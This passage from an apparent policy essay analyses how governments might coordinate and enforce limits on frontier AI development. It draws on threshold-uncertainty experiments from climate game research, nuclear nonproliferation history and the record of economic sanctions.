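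### Experiments with a known line

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which many later experiments build. Six students each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to one another. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it. If all six gave €2 per round, each kept €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

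Barrett attributes the failures to the ban on communication and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one player withdrew from his treaty, the other five would cut their combined contribution from €100 to €84. The sixth would then have to add €36 to save the group and would end up with €4 instead of the €20 a member would keep, so nobody would want to withdraw. But the threat requires the five to contribute too little to save the group and rely on the sixth to make up the difference, which governments might be unwilling to do if the danger were extinction.

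A later experiment had much better results without any communication. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran the game with 324 members of the public at a fair in Barcelona, and every group reached the €120 threshold. In some groups, players started with different sums, from €20 to €60. Those with €20 gave about 71% of their money and those with €60 gave about 47%, so agreement on the threshold did not produce a fair division of the burden.

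### Uncertainty about the line and about the damage

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player received €11 to buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, and each player lost €15 if the group bought too few chips. Players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

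Ten groups played each version. The figures below are averages, in chips.

| What the players knew | Proposed total | Pledge per player | Actual total | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 150, loss of €15 | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 |
| Line at 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 |
| Line between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 |
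| Line between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 |

Uncertainty about the damage did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions. Of the 20 groups that did not know where the threshold was, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four each had a 7% to 20% chance, but none succeeded.

The value of a chip explains the difference. When the threshold was known to be 150, falling one chip short could cost each player €15. When it was somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip within that range lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, a player got back €0.20 from a chip that cost €1, while the whole group got €2.

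Knowing the threshold also changed how players used their pledges. When they knew it, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they did not know it and the loss was fixed, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and many used proposals and pledges to encourage others to give. Two of the ten groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one of its ten players gave far less than promised.

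### How precise the line must be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game to find how much uncertainty players could tolerate. The loss was €15, and each expensive chip cost a net €0.95 after its €0.05 return. Dividing the loss by the net cost gives a range of 15.8 chips, beyond which the theory predicts that coordination will fail.

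| Range of the line | Return to a player from a €1 chip within the range | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | – | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

Behaviour changed sharply near the predicted point. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. No group avoided it in the 140-to-160 version. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so both papers may describe the same groups in those two conditions and should not count as independent confirmations.

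*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an independent test in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Players saw one another's contributions and could revise their pledges halfway through. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

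The fall to 42% is consistent with continued cooperation. Groups gave $101.40 on average, close to the best joint contribution of $106.67, which would have succeeded only 44% of the time. The range was so wide that players could guarantee their safety only by giving all their money. Repeated play, in which players could see whether others were keeping their promises, may have sustained cooperation that the one-round game did not.

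Two other sets of groups received an unexpected warning after the fifth round. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of escape to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement was not statistically significant. About $2 more from each player would have removed the remaining danger, but most groups aimed for the middle of the range rather than its safe end.

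### Whether AI has a line that governments could know

An AI limit would need less outside enforcement if governments knew the point at which developers would lose control of their systems. Current proposals set very different limits. Existing models already exceed Scher and colleagues' cap on training compute, whereas AI Futures Project would let supervised development continue until AI matched the best human experts. The proposals may differ partly because of different attitudes to risk, but neither identifies a point where the danger is known to begin.

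The surveys of AI researchers behind Roussel and colleagues' model show that experts also disagree about how likely catastrophe is. The experiments suggest that this disagreement need not prevent a limit, provided each government expects a large enough loss and the threshold is clear. But a government that doubts the threshold exists cannot use it to coordinate with others.

An example with two rival states shows how the width of the range of possible thresholds could matter. Suppose each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A state that leads by one doubling in training compute gains 15, and its rival loses 15. If both advance, neither gains a lead. As in RAND's model, the danger depends only on the more advanced state. In one case, the threshold is equally likely to fall within any of the next five doublings, and in the other, within any of the next ten.

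| Where the line could lie | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the next five doublings | −5 | 0 | −20 | −35 | Assurance |
| Within the next ten doublings | 5 | 0 | −10 | −25 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The next doubling carries a 20% risk if the range is five doublings and a 10% risk if it is ten. With the narrower range, the risk outweighs the lead, but stopping is the better choice only if a state is more than 75% confident that the other will stop too. With the wider range, each state gains by doubling again, even though the threshold is certain to lie ahead. Five doublings are a 32-fold increase in compute and ten are about a thousandfold increase, so experts could disagree about the threshold by far more than the players in the experiments did, and the states would still face an assurance game if the catastrophe were bad enough.

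A catastrophic threshold measured in compute would also fall as data and algorithms improved. A training run small enough to be safe when governments agreed on the cap might produce a dangerous model a few years later.

Capability is closer to what governments fear, but they would have to measure it with evaluations. When a model completes almost every task in a test, evaluators learn only that it is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require. They cannot tell whether it is slightly or far beyond the test's range, so uncertainty could grow just as systems approached the danger. Even a test with harder tasks would not locate the threshold unless experts agreed on what score implied a loss of control.

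AI has the advantage that few states are capable of developing it, and Barrett finds coordination under uncertainty more plausible in small groups. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if China and the United States must both cut emissions to avoid a climate threshold, each has reason to do so once it is confident that enough others will. The same reasoning applies if either country could cross a dangerous AI threshold alone, but again only if both know roughly where the threshold is.

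### A legal line in place of the physical one

Governments could agree on a legal limit without knowing where the catastrophic threshold lies. Under a compute cap, for example, each state would know what it had to do, and inspectors would know what to look for. The parties could set the cap well below any level they thought dangerous and revise it as they learned more.

Such a line would solve the problem of choosing a common rule but would not remove the reason to break it. In the five-country example with a range of 5 to 15, a treaty could require 3 units from each country. A country that supplied nothing would save 3 but face a 30% risk of losing 6, an expected loss of 1.8. The treaty would therefore need an expected sanction greater than the country's net gain of 1.2. If the physical line were known to be at 10, a treaty requiring 2 units from each country would need no sanction.

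In the game that Hurlstone and colleagues ran, each group's agreed target was the average of its members' proposals. Groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds still pledged less than the target and contributed less than they pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a political one would not be credible. However, the targets in these games carried no penalty, so the results cast doubt on announced targets but don't show whether a legal limit backed by sanctions would work.

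A legal line could work if crossing it reliably triggered a response. In the example with ten doublings, a state that cheats alone gains 5. If its rival catches it in time and takes the same step, each state gets −10. The rival would get −25 if it fell behind, so its threat to match the step is credible. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection exceeds one-third. The legal line makes this deterrence possible by defining what counts as cheating.

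Small violations are harder to deter. Slightly exceeding a known physical threshold would be disastrous, but training a model with 5% more compute than a legal cap allowed might add almost no danger. The other state might overlook the violation rather than resume a race, and a series of such violations could leave the cap meaningless. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine triggered at an agreed level of greenhouse gases would solve the climate problem, but a treaty would need a less destructive punishment that was still credible.

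### From students to governments

The comparisons within each experiment are better evidence than the success rates. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the students' instructions differed only in the information about the threshold or the loss, so the collapse in contributions probably reflects uncertainty about the threshold. The success rates depend on the players and the design, since half of Milinski's groups and all the Barcelona groups succeeded with the same target and 90% risk.

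Some differences between the experiments and AI probably make the results too optimistic. No player gained power by letting the others fall behind, and nobody could hide whether they had contributed once the round ended. Players also knew the exact range of possible thresholds and that every point in it was equally likely, whereas governments disagree about the range and cannot be sure that other governments are stating their real views about it.

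Other differences may make the results too pessimistic. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and attach penalties to an agreement, while the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games had one round of non-binding proposals and pledges. The students also stood to lose only a small sum of money, and governments might be more cautious if they believed a mistake could kill their citizens.

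## Nuclear nonproliferation and restraint supplied by dominant states

Unlike smallpox and CFCs, nuclear weapons give their owners a military advantage, yet they have spread slowly. About 40 countries could build them and only nine have, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI. This is partly because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted few nuclear states and paid or coerced other countries to forgo the weapons. An AI limit might work similarly if one or two dominant states gained enough from it to pay or coerce others to comply.

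### When one state gains enough to act alone

Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), gave the condition under which one member of a group gains by supplying a public good by itself. If the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, and member *i* receives a share *Fᵢ* of the benefit, that member gains by paying the full cost when

*Fᵢ* × *V* > *C*, or *Fᵢ* > *C* / *V*.

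A group with such a member is called privileged. Suppose a basic level of protection is worth 100 to the world and costs 36. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 4 even if it pays the full cost, and the other states receive 60 without paying. If ten equal states shared the benefit, each would receive 10, and none would pay the full cost alone.

A privileged group may still get too little of the good. If a higher level of protection were worth 160 and cost 66, it would add 60 in value to the world at an extra cost of 30. But the dominant state would receive 24 of that 60, which is less than the extra cost, so it would stop at the basic level.

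Even a state that meets the condition does not always act. The United States met it for smallpox eradication, but the campaign was short of money for years.

### One leader or a few

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger used similar reasoning to explain the depression of the 1930s. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Michael Webb and Stephen Krasner summarise his argument that small and medium-sized countries are tempted to free-ride, and that only a dominant state has both the power and the motive to keep the world economy stable. Kindleberger concluded that there had to be "one stabilizer". In a later article, *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988), he noted that governments handled war debts, exchange rates and tariffs better after 1945 than after 1918. He suggested American leadership and the growth of economic knowledge as possible reasons.

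Hegemonic stability theory holds that cooperation depends on a dominant state. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates two versions of it. In the benevolent version, the leader supplies the public good and everyone benefits. In the coercive version, the leader makes smaller states contribute and may keep most of the gains. Both versions assume that the other states cannot organise themselves. In Snidal's models, which drop this assumption, a hegemon's decline can instead leave the world better off and distribute the gains more fairly.

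The protection example can illustrate how. Suppose the dominant state declines, and three large states now receive 17% of the benefit each.

| | One dominant state | Three large states |
|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | Basic | Higher |
| Benefit to each supplier | 40 | 27.2 |
| Cost to each supplier | 36 | 22 |
| Net gain to each supplier | 4 | 5.2 |
| Net gain to the world | 64 | 94 |

None of the three states can gain by withdrawing. If one did, the other two would together receive 34 from basic protection, less than its cost of 36, so they would stop providing it too. Three states can therefore do what Kindleberger thought required a single state, provided each can see whether the others are contributing.

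Critics also questioned whether the theory fitted its main example, free trade. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa, 1989) reports that they disputed the assumption that free trade is a public good, since a government can shut other countries out of its market. Protection from nuclear war or an AI catastrophe fits the theory better, because no state can withhold it from the others. However, a dominant state can withhold the technology it offers in return for restraint.

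### Why both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states

A few nuclear weapons can cancel much of a stronger state's advantage in conventional forces. An ally that acquires them may also draw its protector into a local war or limit the protector's freedom to act (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Each superpower therefore had self-interested reasons to oppose proliferation by friends as well as enemies. Francis Gavin, a historian of American nuclear strategy, regards any benefit to the rest of the world as a welcome by-product of American policy rather than its purpose.

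In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that trouble with allies made both superpowers more willing to enforce nonproliferation. France had become a difficult member of NATO, and China had fallen out with Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in a review for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Labrosse, eds., 2017). He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other. If Nuti is right, the United States and China might need to feel similarly vulnerable to AI before they cooperate to restrain others.

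### Offers, threats and the states left out

Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, five states could keep nuclear weapons and the rest were to renounce them. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) models the treaty as a contract between the nuclear powers and pairs of local rivals. Each pair is in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that arms alone gains influence worth *z* over its rival and pays *c* for the weapons, while the unarmed rival loses *z*. If both arm, each loses only *c*.

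The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state gains by joining and disarming if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The same condition applies whether or not a state's rival joins. Suppose *c* is 2 and there is no penalty. States whose rivalries are worth 3, 8 and 20 then need rewards of 1, 6 and 18 to join. If seven states need 1, two need 6 and one needs 18, a uniform treaty that attracts all ten must give each of them 18, for a total of 180. A treaty that gives each member 1, plus an extra 5 to each of the two states that need 6, attracts nine states with total rewards of 19.

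Verdier finds this pattern in the nuclear regime. Countries such as Mexico and Peru, which were at peace with their neighbours, joined quickly to get access to civilian nuclear technology. Others needed a separate arrangement with a superpower. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it had NATO's protection, whereas neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, but gave up the purchase after the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country.

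Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. In Verdier's model, excluding and penalising the states with the most to lose from disarming costs less than satisfying them. This conflicts with the rational design conjecture that disagreement over who gains leads to wider membership. Excluding such states is also a poor precedent for AI if safety is a weakest-link good. In the example, sponsors who valued each state's restraint at 10 would leave out the state that needed 18. If that state could cause a catastrophe by itself, paying it might be worth far more than paying the other nine.

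### Superpower collusion

Coe and Vaynman argue that the NPT had to be both a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly and a cartel that the superpowers imposed, though scholars had usually explained it as one or the other. Some states would have sought nuclear weapons whatever the others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But this was feasible only if such states were few.

Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons rare is worth 11 to each superpower, and that coercing one unwilling state costs 4. A superpower acting alone could profitably coerce up to two such states. Two superpowers sharing the cost equally could coerce up to five. With six unwilling states, each superpower's share would be 12, which exceeds the benefit of 11, so enforcement would collapse.

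Collusion also kept either superpower from exploiting the other's efforts. If Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow helped its own get the bomb, the United States would have put effort into enforcement only to become weaker relative to the Soviet Union. The superpowers' coercion of a few states also gave other non-nuclear states some assurance that restraint would not leave them exposed, because wide compliance gave each less reason to fear that a rival would get the bomb.

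Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents from the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Its effect is hard to isolate because the United States also used alliances and pressure outside the treaty. When it failed to stop a weapons programme, it tried to limit the arsenal or keep it hidden, as Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) describe in *The End of Inhibition?*.

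### An unequal bargain

The first joint American and Soviet draft banned the spread of nuclear weapons but promised little in return. Many countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text promised non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept the disarmament promise, which caused conflict at every review conference.

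The nuclear powers restrained themselves very little. Their arsenals grew for most of the Cold War, and the START I treaty of 1991 still allowed the United States and the Soviet Union about 6,000 deployed warheads each. The nonproliferation regime stopped most other states from joining the arms race that its two sponsors were already in. A similar AI regime might keep third countries from developing frontier AI while American and Chinese developers continued to work towards it.

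The sponsors' other interests could also override nonproliferation. President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for now. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime depends on. An AI regime sponsored by rivals would face the same danger.

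### Who could supply AI restraint

The distribution of computing power suggests that two states, but not one, would be enough to start with. The United States had about five times China's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and together the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in August 2026.

How far the follower lags behind the leader matters as much as its share. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would delay the most dangerous systems by only around six months, while a joint pause might hold for a couple of years and allow more time to bring in other states.

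Suppose two countries are racing, and each one's racing adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100. A country that takes the lead gains 15, and its rival loses 15. If both race, each expects to lose 20. A country that then stops alone reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10 but loses 15 by falling behind, so Olson's condition fails. If both stop, each is 20 better off than if both race. But either could then gain 5 by cheating, because the lead is worth 15 and the added risk is an expected loss of only 10. The two countries are a small group that could supply restraint jointly, but they would still need enforcement between themselves.

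Dominant states could supply restraint by three routes.

| Route | Nuclear precedent | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain themselves | The promise to negotiate disarmament | Slow or stop their own frontier training | Followers may catch up |
| Pay others to refrain | Civilian technology and security guarantees | Access to chips, models or shared profits | Either side may stop keeping the bargain |
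| Deny others the means | Controls on nuclear fuel and equipment | Controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Followers may build their own supply |

Denial worked best while the superpowers controlled the supply of nuclear fuel, which Verdier says they effectively monopolized through 1977. During that time, they could close a gap in the treaty by demanding full inspections even from buyers that had not joined it. Advanced chips come from similarly few sources today, but chip controls also encourage other countries to develop alternatives. Denial alone doesn't restrain the state that imposes it, and the United States could use the same controls to win a race or to protect a pause.

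The nuclear regime hardly tested self-restraint by dominant states. Self-restraint matters more for AI if the main danger is losing control of the most advanced system, because those states are likely to build that system first.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager model the payment route. Two states accumulate basic AI knowledge, and the leader begins some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and produces a discovery with probability *ν*. Each discovery at the frontier has probability *θ* of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner receives *τ* in every later period and the loser loses *κ*. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states.

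A discovery is worth *α* per period. The leader gets all of this if it alone has the discovery, and each state gets half if both do. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they stop cooperating permanently.

The laggard gets knowledge without doing the research itself, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader tries out new technology. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, *ν* is 0.4, *θ* is 0.1, *α* is 0.9, *τ* is 1 and *κ* is 4, and research by either state causes both an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period. The result depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

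| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Sharing |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

When the gap is small, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. When the gap is large, the leader has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. The laggard would still race, because each discovery is worth the effort even if it never wins. A gap of two discoveries discourages the laggard but is still small enough to worry the leader.

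This middle range is not always necessary. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without getting anything in return. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share to prevent them however far ahead it is. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

Less intuitively, higher stakes can help produce a deal, because the leader will offer one only if it sees some danger of defeat. In the example, lowering *κ* from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to offer one.

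The model doesn't specify how long a period lasts, so it doesn't show whether China's lag of around six months is in the workable range. In the example, the leader takes five periods on average to make two discoveries, which could mean months or years. The workable range also changes with the other values.

#### Why technology may work better than money

A leader could pay cash instead, but its lead would then grow with every discovery it made. Eventually the leader would be too far ahead to fear a race and would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would resume research before that point, and the leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier. This reasoning can repeat until neither state agrees to the deal in the first place. If the leader made a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and race.

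Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing it. But Stafford and Trager find cases where only cash works, so neither technology nor cash is always better.

Stafford and Trager also find that some deals survive when one side cannot be monitored. If the leader cannot see the laggard's research, the laggard may still comply when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious damage. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. That deal may eventually collapse by bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, so their results do not show that a deal would survive if both sides could hide their work.

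#### What the nuclear bargain says about sharing

Stafford and Trager use the NPT as their historical case. In the 1960s, several countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to make concessions, while most others were far enough away to value civilian help more. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was an exchange of this kind. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some non-members. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning over the countries that had to give up the option of a bomb. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made membership a condition of help, which persuaded some states to join.

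Sharing technology can also help a state break the bargain later. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to begin a weapons programme. Civilian and dangerous uses may be harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, because a method that improves a commercial model may also improve a dangerous one. In Gan's model, the faster the follower learned from the leader, the less time the leader had to respond to a breakout. The small gap between leader and follower that keeps the leader to the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model would therefore make inspections more urgent.

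The deal also leaves the leader free to develop transformative AI. The model includes accidents during development but not the risk that the final system escapes control. It shows how one state might persuade another to leave a race, which helps most if the main danger comes from having more racers. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

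### The leader's temptation to race

The main objection to relying on a dominant state is that it may be the state most tempted to race. It has the most chips and the best chance of winning, so it may give up more than any other state by accepting a limit. In Olson's terms, a state with a large share of the benefit may also have to make an unusually large sacrifice.

How strongly this applies depends on the limit. In the RAND example, developing AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If the leader has a 90% chance of being first and a ban would leave both states with 0, the leader gives up an expected 9.2 under the ban and the laggard 2.8, before counting the risk of catastrophe. The leader would need to see a much larger danger than the laggard would, or expect to lose more from it, before it preferred the ban.

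A safety standard that slowed both states equally would leave the leader's chance of winning at 90%. Racing could then add at most 10 percentage points, worth 0.8, whereas each of two evenly matched states could gain up to 50 points, worth 4. A dominant state therefore has less reason to cheat on a limit that preserves its lead, and in Roussel and colleagues' model such a leader may pause even while the trailing state races.

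If the leader slowed down alone and the rival drew level, the leader's chance would fall from 90% to 50%, a loss of 3.2. The reply to the objection is therefore stronger for mutual restraint than for unilateral restraint, and it requires the leader to be confident that the rival has slowed down too.

A dominant state could also restrain others while exempting itself, as the nuclear powers largely did. Smaller states could do little about that, but China could resume racing. China therefore has a better bargaining position than most countries had in the NPT negotiations, and less reason to accept a limit that merely preserved the American lead. To get China's agreement, the United States might also have to offer technology or a share of the profits, and accept inspection of its own data centres.

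## Sanctions against a state that breaks a limit: the nuclear record and AI proposals

The superpowers kept nuclear weapons scarce partly by threatening states that wanted them. Such threats work only if the target believes them, and a government often has good reason not to punish a state that has already cheated. An AI limit adds another difficulty, because the states that agreed to it might have to act before a violation succeeded.

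### Why a target may not believe a threat

Sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them. Suppose a chip embargo would end a violation that harms each of ten states by 3, for a total benefit of 30. If the only chip exporter is one of the ten and would lose 5 in sales, imposing the embargo would leave it worse off by 2. If several states could impose the embargo, each would prefer that another do it.

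Both sides may also gain by cancelling the punishment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, each state gets 2 a round if both race permanently after one of them cheats. They could each get 3 by agreeing to forget the violation. A state that expects this agreement gains 1 by cheating and loses nothing afterwards, so the threat doesn't deter it.

Barrett built this objection into his 1994 paper on self-enforcing agreements and developed it in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He requires a punishment to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a country cheats, the others must do at least as well by punishing it as by returning immediately to full cooperation.

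A short penance can meet this condition. Suppose State B cheats and must then show restraint for one round while State A races. A gets 4 in that round, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving B. B gets 4 when it cheats and 1 during the penance, a total of 5 over two rounds instead of the 6 it would get by showing restraint in both. If B refuses the penance, it gets 2 in that round and still faces the same penance in the next, so it does better to accept. This holds if B values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

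Larger groups are more tempted to forgive a cheater. In the treaty model from the Montreal section, a country that contributes loses 1, and every country gains 0.3. Suppose one member cheats and must then contribute for a round while all the others withhold.

| Members | Each punisher's payoff from punishing | Payoff from forgiving at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | They punish |
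| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | They forgive |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.0 | They forgive |

Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, showed that a treaty can escape this limit by letting only a few members punish. If 100 countries belong and three of them punish a cheater by withholding their contributions for a round, each of the three gets 29.1 instead of 29, so they have no reason to forgive. The cheater loses 0.9, more than the 0.7 it gained by cheating. But the other 96 members also lose 0.9 each, and they could easily afford to pay the three punishers to relent.

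For an AI limit, the form of the penance matters as much as the number of punishers. Letting the victim race for a round would endanger everyone, including the victim. In an assurance game, the victim would also do worse by racing than by forgiving, because R is higher than T. Transferring chips from the cheater to the victim would avoid both problems. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the governing council could impose a related penalty by making a violator give up AI hardware.

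### How states have made joint sanctions credible

Lisa Martin studied about a hundred episodes of economic sanctions since 1945 in her book *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other states joined in more fully when the leading state bore substantial costs itself, and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Accepting costs shows that the leader means to continue, and an institution lets members link the sanctions to their other dealings with one another.

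After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain persuaded its partners in the European Community to ban Argentine imports. Martin argues that the Community made this possible by letting members tie their support to other disputes, such as the one over the Community's budget. The United States had less success that year when it pressed European governments to abandon a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. It was asking its allies to give up trade with the Soviet Union while it continued to sell grain there itself.

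The same problem could arise with chips. If the American government asked the Netherlands to stop selling chipmaking machines to a violator while American companies kept selling it chips, the Dutch would have little reason to comply.

### Nuclear sanctions that worked as threats

Sanctions rarely stop a nuclear weapons programme that has already begun. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that they work mainly by deterring states from starting one. Laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s made the American threat credible by requiring aid cut-offs in certain cases. States that depended heavily on American trade or protection then had a strong reason not to begin. The states that still started programmes were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed fell on the targets least likely to give in.

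This selection effect could be large. Suppose 20 states want the bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. The other four start programmes and face sanctions, which stop one. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25%, although the policy stopped 17 of the 20 states.

But the record would look the same if the 16 had never wanted the bomb and the threat had achieved nothing. Miller therefore compares states over time and by their dependence on the United States. He finds that fewer programmes began after the threat became credible, and that the states still pursuing weapons were those less exposed to American pressure. This is better evidence than a count of sanctions, though the NPT and wider inspections were also spreading in the same period.

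The United States twice relaxed sanctions on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Americans then needed Pakistan to help arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a waiver, and a $3.2 billion aid package followed. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until 1990, when George H. W. Bush declined, a year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and came under new sanctions. The United States largely lifted them after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again.

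The law had limited the president's freedom to forgive, as Miller's argument requires, but Congress could change it. Governments enforcing an AI limit would face the same pressure to forgive a violator that was an ally or a large customer.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice to leave. North Korea's neighbours had reason to avoid a war because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and made them much heavier in 2016 and 2017, but by then North Korea had nuclear weapons.

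Monitoring of the sanctions later broke down. A panel of UN experts had reported on violations since 2009, and the Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal, and the mandate ended on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force. Eleven countries set up a monitoring team outside the UN, but the team lacks the Council's authority.

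The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure to prevent a veto of this kind. If a participant complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so it could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025. The Council failed to extend the relief, and the sanctions returned in late September over Russian and Chinese objections.

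Snapback let sanctions return without the great powers' agreement, but it could not force those powers to apply them. Russia and China said the return had no legal force. The Europeans had also waited to use snapback until more than four years after Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Using it sooner would have meant giving up what remained of the deal.

The deal had already had the opposite problem in 2018, when the United States left it and reimposed its own sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The threat of sanctions gives a state a reason to comply only if it can avoid them by complying.

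An AI treaty could adopt the reversed default. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators would have to switch off chips whenever inspectors could no longer confirm that nobody was using them for prohibited work. The draft also considers devices that would let the governing council disable chips remotely. Neither measure would require members to agree on a new embargo, but a state that controlled its own data centres could still refuse to comply.

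### Sabotage as a sanction

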